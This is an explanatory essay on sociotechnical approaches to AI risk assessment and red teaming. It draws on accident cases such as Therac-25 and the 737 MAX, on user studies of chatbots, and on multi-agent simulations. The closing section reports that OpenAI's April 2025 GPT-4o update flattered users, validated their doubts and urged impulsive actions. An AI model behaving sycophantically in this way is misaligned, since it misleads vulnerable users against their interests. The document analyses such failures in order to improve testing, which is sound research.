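# Sociotechnical approaches to AI risk assessment and red teaming

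## What risk assessment, red teaming and "sociotechnical" mean

Risk assessment means identifying hazards, estimating their likelihood and severity, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. Red teaming is organised testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use both before they release a product. With large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, they mostly examine the model itself, checking what answers it gives, what tasks it can perform and how well it resists users who try to get round its restrictions. A sociotechnical approach also examines the people who use the system, the organisations that run it and the society around it. Its advocates argue that much of the harm from AI arises from the way the model interacts with them, and that testing the model alone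 will miss this harm.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is an actual injury or loss to a person, group or institution. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. The distinction is standard in systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex technologies such as aircraft and nuclear plants. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the field's lessons to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They explain that hazards matter to engineers because engineers can act on them before anyone gets hurt, either by redesigning the system so that the dangerous state never arises or by adding a control that returns the system to normal. For example, a pharmacy chatbot that works from an out-of-date list of drug interactions is in a hazardous state. Harm occurs if a customer relies on it and takes two drugs that react badly together.

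Risk covers what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. This classic formulation comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). The paper uses the example of an ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it, but the risk is much greater in a rowboat than in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. Safeguards reduce risk but never eliminate it. Knowledge is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who doesn't.

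To put this on a quantitative footing, the analyst lists everything that might go wrong and attaches two entries to each item. Risk is the whole list, a set of triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ a measure of the damage. Kaplan and Garrick object to the common shorthand that risk is probability *times* consequence. They keep the two separate because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can give the same product. Adding up the probabilities from the most severe scenario to the least gives a curve that shows, for each amount of damage, the chance of at least that much. The damage can also have several dimensions, such as lives and property, which no single figure expresses well.

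Consider a chatbot that gives medical advice. One scenario is that it states a wrong dose and the user takes it. The probability of that outcome is a product of several others:

p = P(user asks about a dose) × P(answer is wrong, given the question) × P(user acts on it, given a wrong answer) × P(nobody steps in, given that the user acts)

A developer who tests the model with a prepared set of medical questions is estimating the second term. The other three concern the user and whoever is nearby, such as a pharmacist, a relative or a nurse. The damage also depends on the user's age, weight and other medicines. In a different scenario, the user leaves out the symptom that matters, the chatbot replies sensibly to the incomplete description, and the user stays at home with a heart attack. A grader who sees only the question and the reply may find no mistake. Harm can also occur without any bad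 answer, for example when a clinic replaces its telephone line with a chatbot and patients who cannot use the chatbot go without advice.

All of these fit the formula. A risk assessment is limited by the analyst's list of scenarios, and Kaplan and Garrick discuss a critic who complains that any such list is incomplete. Their remedy is to add a category, "other", for the scenarios nobody has thought of, and to base its probability on whatever evidence exists. Some evidence is always available, because nothing in the category has happened yet. That may be strong evidence for a technology with decades of operating records, but it is weak for a chatbot in its first month, and weaker still if users could come to harm without anyone connecting it to the product.

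In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) also see a gap in the formula. They reviewed standards, textbooks and papers on risk evaluation, for AI and for older technologies, and found none that included the interaction of people, organisations and machines in the mathematical expression. The closest was a textbook formula by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, which multiplies probability and severity by people's exposure and vulnerability and sums the results, giving the kind of single number that Kaplan and Garrick rejected. Flehmig and colleagues propose a multiplier between 0 and 2, which is lower when operators are better trained and the organisation has a stronger safety culture. They leave open how to calculate it. The multiplier also applies to the whole set of scenarios at once, whereas better training would presumably make only some accidents less likely.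 Adding social scenarios to the list looks like a simpler fix.

### Red teaming, from war plans to model outputs

The term "red teaming" comes from war games, in which the red team plays the opponent. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, connect the colour with the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in US exercises during the Cold War.

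Defence officials later gave the term a wider meaning. The Defense Science Board advises the US Secretary of Defense, and its report *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) counts as a red team any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. That includes devil's advocates and independent advisory boards as well as teams that imitate an adversary, for example by attacking computer systems. In one programme, small groups of young officers and civilian engineers had to invent ways of defeating US missile defences without being given classified information about them. They demonstrated several of their devices in flight tests, though the Board could not tell whether the missile programme had changed much as a result.

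The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) gives a definition that is further from role-play. It defines red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking to help someone make a better decision. A red team of this kind can find flaws in a plan before anyone acts on it, and the handbook suggests that one could have improved the analysis behind the Iraq war.

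Computer security adopted the red team's role as an adversary but dropped most of its other roles. Majumdar and colleagues date the change to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending teams to attack classified systems. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *red team* as an authorised group that imitates an attacker against an enterprise's security. Its *red team exercise* entry names the organisation's missions and business processes as the target. Testers may send staff fraudulent emails or try to walk into the building, so they are still attacking a working organisation, including its people.

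In AI, the target of red teaming also narrowed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), reports that many people now understand an AI red team as a group that tries to "break" a model by getting it to produce unwanted outputs. The testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly in different ways until the model does it or they give up. Most exercises treat the model in isolation from any larger product. *STAR* (2024), using a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise describes red teaming as a method for testing model behaviour, distinct from evaluating social impact, though its scope includes harmful answers to innocent questions. Governments took up the practice too. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required developers of models that posed serious security or public health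 risks to share their red-team results.

Practitioners appear to share the narrow view. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of hostile prompts, and concluded that their idea of risk led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. This sample is too small to show how common the problem is across the industry, but the prompt collections also provide evidence of the narrow view. AdvBench, a widely used set of 500 adversarial strings, defines harm as a breach of the model's own safety constraints, whether or not anyone is hurt.

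Red teaming has narrowed partly because testers have limited time and bad outputs are easy to count. But finding a bad output proves only that a weakness exists, and CSET points out that failing to find one does not prove the model safe. Majumdar and colleagues make the more basic objection that testing something already built misses the early questioning of assumptions that red teaming was for, and they want to restore that wider purpose. In the case of the medical chatbot, a red team at the planning stage could have asked whether the clinic should close its telephone line, while a team that receives the finished model can only try to make it say something dangerous.

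The Defense Science Board's chairman called the record of red teaming in the US Department of Defense "mixed at best", and the committee observed that the organisations that most need red teams often have a culture hostile to them. A former member of US Central Command's red team, writing in War on the Rocks, attributes a later decline in the practice to short deadlines, scarce resources and planners who disliked being challenged. AI companies that widened their red teaming could expect the same resistance.

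### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

The word "sociotechnical" came from research on British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London was looking for working practices that raised output without heavy capital spending. The newly nationalised coal industry was a natural place to look, since productivity had not kept pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism averaged 20%. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) describes how Ken Bamforth, a former miner whom the Institute was training as a researcher, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported a different way of working there.

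Mechanised pits generally used the "longwall" method, which brought large numbers of men together, gave each a single task and left coordination to supervisors, who had become coercive. In the colliery's new Haighmoor seam, better control of the roof had made shorter faces possible. With union support, the miners had proposed working there in small groups that exchanged roles and shifts and largely ran themselves, as miners had done before mechanisation. Trist found low absenteeism, few accidents and high output, in sharp contrast to the rest of the pit. He concluded that machinery does not determine how people must organise around it, and that performance depends on how well the machinery and the organisation fit together, so researchers should study them as one system. His evidence is a comparison within one colliery, which he, a founder of the approach, recalled three decades later. The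 new seam also differed physically from the old ones, so the organisation of work may not explain the whole difference. The comparison does show that miners could combine mechanised production with more than one social arrangement.

The term has since spread to AI policy. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf use it much as Trist did, to mean that how well a technology works and what effects it has depend on how its design interacts with social forces. They present sociotechnical analysis as a complement to technical analysis, and conclude that a developer's duties continue after release. They also complain that the term is used loosely. NIST's 2023 risk framework calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical", but other official documents use the word without defining it, and some technologists use it to set social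 problems aside as someone else's job.

Research papers have the same problem. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) collected 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways and had annotators label each paper's goal. The most frequent label was "underspecified", though the annotators read only titles and abstracts, and some of the papers may state their goals more clearly in the full text. The phrase "sociotechnical alignment" also has no settled meaning. Dönmez and Falenska use it to refer to the social desirability of what an AI system does, while Flehmig and colleagues use it to refer to how smoothly the system, its operators and their organisation work together.

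### Three claims and an argument

People who call AI sociotechnical may mean that AI harms have social causes, that testing should measure effects on people, or that affected people should take part in testing.

The claim about causes is the best established in safety research. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. They cite a model that US health providers used to allocate extra care. Its developers used past spending as a proxy for medical need. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. It could have made the same error even if it had predicted spending perfectly. The developers had worried about bias but had not seen that their choice of measure would produce it.

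On measurement, *Reality Check* (2025) calls for a new system for evaluating AI's real-world effects. For the medical chatbot, that would mean recording how many users reached the right care, as well as how many answers were correct.

The claim about participation concerns who decides what to test. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that the views of affected communities are often absent from safety evaluation or included only as a token. Gillespie and colleagues note that social media companies first relied on their own employees to judge harmful content and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. One argument for participation is that affected people know of scenarios the analyst would miss. Another is that they have a right to a say in risks they will bear, even if they identify no new scenarios.

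Someone can accept one of these claims without the others. A hospital could measure what happens to patients who use a chatbot without asking any patient how to design the study. A company could invite patients to write hostile prompts for an isolated model and never learn what happened to users. A developer might agree that harms have social causes but think its own money is best spent on testing the model, and leave the rest to hospitals and regulators.

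The argument for widening risk assessment and red teaming starts from the claim about causes:

1. The harm an AI system does depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what surroundings, as well as on the model.
2. Tests of the model before launch miss some of that harm.
3. Companies, experts and governments have often recognised harm of this kind late, after many people had suffered it.
4. Regulation cannot be counted on to catch it in time.

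Conclusion: those who assess and red-team AI systems should take social context into account.

A sceptic could accept all four premises and still doubt the conclusion, because the premises establish that testing the model is insufficient but leave open whether anyone has a method that does better at a tolerable cost. The conclusion also doesn't by itself imply that affected people should join the tests. Justifying that would require either evidence that they find harms other testers miss, or the separate moral argument that they are entitled to take part.

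## Does harm depend on context?

The first premise is that the harm an AI system does depends on its context as well as on the model. Safety engineers reached a similar conclusion about older machines after decades of investigating accidents. Advocates of the sociotechnical approach rely heavily on that work, but its best-known cases support the premise less clearly than these advocates sometimes suggest.

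### Accidents in which the parts work

Engineers traditionally tried to make a system safe by making each part reliable. The sociologist Charles Perrow challenged this approach in 1984. As Kroll and colleagues summarise his argument, failure is a "normal" behaviour of complex systems. It results from interactions that the designers did not foresee, since they would probably have redesigned the system if they had. For this reason, safety scientists call safety an emergent property, meaning that it cannot be determined by examining each part separately.

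A component test checks only whether a component behaves as specified under conditions the tester has assumed. Kroll and colleagues class language model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, as component tests, even when the questions are about safety or bias. They regard good scores as necessary but not sufficient.

One of their examples is the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. The operators insisted that they had followed procedure, and investigators did not trace the accident to a specific component failure. Engineers had been running the reactor in ways its designers never intended, and had made small, badly recorded changes to its control rods. But the same paper describes a Soviet nuclear industry that ignored design flaws, and a critic could reasonably call a flawed design a faulty part. Almost any accident can be described as one in which every part met its specification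 but the specification was wrong. A more useful version of the claim is that testing each part against its specification would not have revealed the danger.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. No authority officially investigated the case, so the computer scientist Nancy Leveson reconstructs it in *Medical Devices* from lawsuits, government records and letters.

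The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment, with a target and a filter between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the target and filter into place. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received a huge dose. Earlier machines had hardware interlocks that prevented this, but AECL replaced many of them with software checks in the Therac-25.

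AECL analysed the machine's safety in 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. AECL left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

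In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she wanted electrons, then quickly corrected the mistake. The screen marked the settings as verified. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did. At another clinic, staff saw an average of 40 underdose messages on some days. The patient was getting up to fetch help, but she could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations put his dose at between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months after the treatment.

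The Therac-20, an earlier model, contained the same software error, but it still had its hardware interlocks and injured nobody. Leveson concludes that safety is a quality of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself.

The comparison between the Therac-25 and the Therac-20 is persuasive because both machines had the same error and only the surroundings differed. Because the software was defective, the comparison does not show that accidents happen when every part works. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe the case as fairly unusual for that reason. They write that most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, such as a condition that nobody thought to specify. The surroundings that protected the Therac-20's patients were also mechanical, not social. The social factors in the case were the operator's training,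 in which she was taught that an overdose was virtually impossible, and her habit of carrying on after error messages, which she had learned from seeing so many harmless ones.

### Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX fits the premise better, because Boeing misjudged the system's users in its tests. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

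The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS coming on by mistake. Pilots flew a simulator in which the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, moved as MCAS would have moved it. The simulation did not include any of the faults that could set MCAS off, so the pilots did not experience the other effects of a false sensor reading. It would also have shaken the control column to warn of a stall and brought up alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. Boeing assumed, in line with Federal Aviation Administration guidance, that crews would recognise the problem and correct it at once. It rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

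In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The plane's MCAS software had pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew had countered it each time until the final few. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing all 157 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that in each crash, the failure of a single sensor had triggered MCAS.

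The sensors did fail, but MCAS responded to the false readings as Boeing had designed it to. Boeing had tested how pilots would respond, but not how they would respond when facing several alarms at once. The outcome also depended partly on who was in the cockpit. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, another crew in the same aircraft had dealt with the same fault by switching off the automatic control of the stabiliser, and had landed safely.

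Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing also pointed regulators to the subsystem's successful record in a military aircraft, the KC-46 tanker, although the version in the MAX differed in important ways. AI developers face a similar temptation to rely on a model's good performance in one product whenever they put it into another.

Both cases show that a component test can miss a lethal hazard, but not how often this happens, because investigators study machines that have crashed or injured people and seldom write up the ones whose component tests were good enough. To measure the gap for AI, researchers have to directly compare what a model does in a test with what happens when people use it.

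### Three levels of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose a framework for making such comparisons. The authors, all then at Google DeepMind, divide evaluation into three levels:

- Capability evaluation tests what a model or its components output, apart from real use.
- Human-interaction evaluation tests what happens to people when they use the system.
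- Systemic-impact evaluation studies the system's effects on institutions, groups or society.

Their worked example is misinformation. At the capability level, a tester can check a model's statements against Wikipedia or another reference, or measure how closely its images resemble real photographs. Neither test shows whether anyone will be misled. Few people would believe a realistic video of a cat scuba diving, but a genuine photograph with a misleading caption can deceive people.

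At the human-interaction level, researchers test whether people believe the output. They can show participants real and synthetic material and ask them to tell the two apart, or measure whether their opinions change after reading it. The results vary with participants' prior beliefs, their trust in the source and how often they have seen the claim. These studies can also reveal side effects of a safeguard. Some earlier research found that labelling certain items as fake made people more inclined to believe unlabelled ones, an effect a developer would miss by testing only whether the labels appeared correctly.

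The systemic level covers effects such as falling trust in the news, or the spread of false synthetic material through the information people rely on. Researchers can forecast these effects before a product is released, but can measure them only after many people have used it for some time.

An incident from May 2023 involved all three levels. An AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter, several news outlets reported it as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. A capability test could have shown that a model could produce a convincing picture of a fake event. An experiment with journalists could have estimated how many would believe it. The effect on the market also depended on how newsrooms check pictures and how quickly traders react to headlines. The fall was presumably brief because corrections arrived quickly.

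Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the safety evaluations that researchers had applied to generative AI by 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The team included the evaluations that it and its reviewers knew about, and did not assume the survey was complete. It counted each evaluation once, so a small set of test questions had the same weight as a long study with human participants. Question sets are much cheaper to produce, so some imbalance was to be expected even if researchers thought all three levels equally important.

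The percentages describe the field less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. Later work describes the same imbalance qualitatively. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, from the same team, reviewed more than 200 evaluations in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024) and found that most focused on the model. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) still describes most safety evaluations as tests of isolated prompts and responses.

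This imbalance would matter little if capability scores predicted what happens at the other levels, because developers could then run the cheaper capability tests and infer the other results.

### From the model's score to the user's result

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested that inference directly in *ChatBench*. They took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b each answered every question 50 times on their own. In the main study, 650 paid participants answered some of the questions unaided and others after a conversation with one of the models, earning a small bonus for each correct answer.

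The standard way to run the benchmark is to give the model the full question and require a single-letter answer. Scores from this method differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model reply in its own words, the difference fell to 10 points. About half of the apparent gap therefore came from the artificial test format, and a better test of the model alone could remove that half.

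The rest of the gap came from the conversation. People often left out part of the question, which made the model's answer worse. They also caught some of its mistakes, especially with the weaker model, which made more of them. These effects partly offset each other and shrank the difference between the two models. Without users, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b. With users, its lead was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. Anyone who chose between the models based on their scores without users would have expected a much larger benefit than users got.

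The model's solo accuracy on a question was also a poor guide to users' accuracy on it. The correlation was about 0.45, so one accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users had performed as the model did. Both models are now old. The study is also evidence about prediction more than about harm, because a wrong answer to a physics question hurts nobody.

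The gap is wider for medical advice, where the evidence bears more directly on harm. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 members of the public used language models to identify the condition in a set of medical scenarios. The models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A developer who assumed that users would do as well as the models would have expected them to fail about one time in twenty, but they failed about two times in three.

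People who can't name their condition may still avoid harm by going to hospital. People working from a scenario may also describe symptoms differently from people who are ill. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that users get the full benefit of a model's medical knowledge.

Hua and colleagues looked for a cause in how the conversation starts. Medical tests of AI models usually open with a clear description of the case, whereas patients often start with something vague or mistaken. The researchers wrote four cases that opened with a message such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and revealed the danger over later turns. In July 2026 they ran the cases on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. In the vomiting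 case, none of the models began by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines. That patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin, and could have been in a life-threatening condition.

The researchers then added a short instruction to the system that told the model to ask the questions most likely to change its assessment of urgency before giving any advice. The premature advice disappeared in all 12 combinations. Because the model itself had not changed, testing it alone would have missed this hazard in some products and reported it in others where the developer had already dealt with it. Even with the instruction, the chatbots did not reliably draw out the decisive facts when a second language model played the patient and revealed only what they asked about.

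This demonstration used four hand-picked cases, ran each one once and involved no human patients. It shows that a plausible cause of the gap was still present in models from 2026, but only another trial with human participants could measure how large the gap now is. A simulated patient is a weak substitute unless researchers have checked it against real ones, and the same is true of simulated users in mental-health tests. To better predict how people would do, Chang and colleagues had to train their simulated user on real conversations, which raised the correlation by more than 20 points.

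Tests that add context can also mislead. Hua and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in which the chatbot advised seeking care within a day or two, instead of going to an emergency department, in more than half of the emergency cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined the test. The 51.6% figure pooled 16 variations of each case, and on the basic versions of the four clear emergencies the chatbot had made the error once. More natural wording did not make six newer models consistently less safe. They underestimated the urgency more often when the description was sparse, and overestimated it more often when the description included objective signs of illness. This supports the premise, since the direction of the error depended on what the patient said, but it also means that a dramatic failure rate may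 depend a good deal on how the researchers set up the test.

### From one user to many

A system that serves each user well can produce bad results for a group. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied this in *Worse Together* using AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as booking appointments. They compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team of agents, one for each user. The agents in the team could message one another, but the users had competing needs and shared a limited resource.

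The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings. In one, scientists shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers needed to get corrections into a shared project before a deadline. The third was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant rescheduling a routine appointment. The fourth involved group food orders and travel bookings. They chose tasks that current models could handle for a single user, so that any shortfall would reflect poor coordination rather than a lack of ability.

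The shared agent did better in all four settings. The table gives the results for two of Anthropic's models in the settings with comparable scores. The clinic figure is the share of cases in which the urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient was rebooked. The other figures are the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

| Setting | Model | One shared agent | One agent per user |
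|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Programming deadline | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Programming deadline | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the shared agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

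The causes differed between settings. In the computing task, agents in larger teams tended to do nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, an agent often completed the order before reading a message that contained someone's request. At the clinic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol ran both the teams and the shared agent, and its success rate depended on how the callers and agents were organised. When each patient's details came in a single call, the teams succeeded in 92.8% of cases and the shared agent in 96.8%. When the same kind of information came in over several calls, the teams' success rate fell to 56.9% and the shared agent's only to 92.6%.

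Simple changes closed the gap. At the clinic, the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95.3%, higher than the shared agent's rate without those instructions. Separate agents therefore don't necessarily do worse, but a developer who tested one agent with one user would have had no reason to write the instructions.

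The study used simulations with no human users, and language models helped write the scenarios. A simulated clinic is also very different from a real health service. The study is good evidence that individual performance does not predict group performance, but much weaker evidence about how much harm such failures cause in practice.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found a related problem in a traffic experiment with agents and 240 human participants. When the agents all received the same warning about a road, they kept avoiding it even though it was less crowded, which made their journeys longer. People's responses varied more, which may have helped them spread out between the roads. The paper attributes the agents' behaviour to their similarity. Avoiding a road after a warning is sensible for one driver, so a test of a single agent would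 probably have found nothing wrong.

### Tracing systemic effects to a product

Researchers can rerun events with a different arrangement of agents only in a simulation. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that systemic effects are hard to assess because societies are complex and many things change at once. If trust in the news falls after a chatbot becomes popular, the cause could be the chatbot, a rival product, social media or an election. An effect may also be too small to detect in any one user but still matter across millions.

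One approach is to compare places where people had access to a product with places where they did not. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study that did this for Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The simplest version of the calculation is:

effect ≈ (change where people had access) − (change where they did not)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both places equally, such as a general decline in the website's popularity. The method works only if activity in the two places would otherwise have changed in the same way. It also requires a place without chatbot access, and such places become scarce as competing chatbots spread. Researchers may then be able to estimate the effect of chatbots in general but not of one company's product.

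A small pilot avoids some of these problems. A hospital, for example, can introduce a system in some wards and not others. But the result may not hold at full scale. An applicant who uses AI to write a better cover letter may gain an advantage, for example, but it disappears once every applicant does the same.

This limits what anyone can do with the claim that systemic harm depends on context, but it doesn't count against the claim itself. Weidinger and Isaac assign most of the responsibility for the systemic level to public bodies and other outside parties, and the developer of a single model could fairly say that it lacks the data to assess systemic harm alone. Advocates of wider assessment also have little basis for blaming a particular product for a broad social trend.

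### Hazards that travel with the model

The claim that harm depends on context is hardest to defend for weapons. If a model can give a novice expert help with making a biological weapon, it can do so through a medical chatbot, a homework assistant or a plain text interface. A product with many millions of users will probably reach someone who wants that help, so the developer gains little from knowing that the typical user is harmless. In such cases it seems reasonable to test the model itself and assume the worst about where it will be used and by whom.

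The same kind of product that Section 1 used for medical advice shows why. A simplified version for weapons would be:

p = P(someone tries to cause harm) × P(model gives real help, given an attempt) × P(attempt succeeds, given that help)

The first and third terms depend on context: the person's intentions and skill, their access to materials and a laboratory, and the chance that somebody stops them. But if the second term is close to zero, the model adds almost no risk of this kind, whatever the other two are. A capability test can therefore provide reassurance without a study of users.

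*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur build a weapon. Even a failed test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough, because small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result considerably.

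Developers rely on indirect tests because they cannot ethically watch an amateur try to make a real weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. It also lists human uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a difficult or dangerous task with a model's help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for including people in tests in this way. It describes how Google asked experts to judge how accurately its Gemini models answered 50 hostile questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The exercise did not show what a person with bad intentions could have done with the answers. An uplift trial takes context into account because its result depends on the participants' skill and equipment.

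Most harms depend on context, but those that require a rare and dangerous capability are a partial exception. If careful testing shows that a model lacks the capability, the developer can set that harm aside for now without studying context. If the model has it, the amount of harm still depends on who uses the model and what obstacles they face, but the possible damage may be great enough to justify restricting the model before anyone has measured either. With medical advice, misinformation and shared bookings, the model's abilities are ordinary and often useful, and its test score alone gives little idea of how people will fare.

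## How harm to chatbot users went unrecognised at launch

The second premise is that tests before launch miss some of the harm an AI system does. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a useful case because the company explained in unusual detail how it had tested the update and why it went ahead. It published this account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users or flatter them against the truth or their own interests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the same events for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

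OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

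Sycophancy is a hazard, though praise for a silly café does little harm. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, any of which could harm someone who was already unwell or about to make a serious decision. According to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

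### The release process, step by step

OpenAI lists several checks that a new version of a model goes through before release. The first is offline evaluation, which tests the model on prepared prompts or conversations outside the live product. These tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be. The April update generally scored well, including on tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy specifically.

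OpenAI's own experts then spot-check the model by talking to it and judging whether it seems helpful and respectful. Staff call these "vibe checks" and use them to catch what the automated tests miss. Some of the experts reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

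Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them that the team had objected to the version, known internally as HH, because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also place this check after the trial with live users, whereas OpenAI lists it before. If the employees are right, the managers who approved the release had been warned of a specific problem, and ignoring that is harder to excuse than ignoring a vague unease. In both accounts, the experts had doubts before the launch.

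The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, though OpenAI also tested how its models answered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It also tested for false statements and deception, but used those tests more to track overall progress than to stop a launch. OpenAI doesn't give the update's safety scores, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the versions with the highest scores on intelligence and safety were chosen for the live trial, so HH presumably did well. Tests built around malicious users would not have covered harm to a lonely user who wants reassurance.

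OpenAI reserves red teaming for frontier models and for products that introduce new kinds of risk. It doesn't say whether it red-teamed the April update, which might not have qualified because it revised the personality of an existing model. Conventional red teaming could also have missed the flattery, since flattered users are usually pleased with the reply and nobody is attacking the model.

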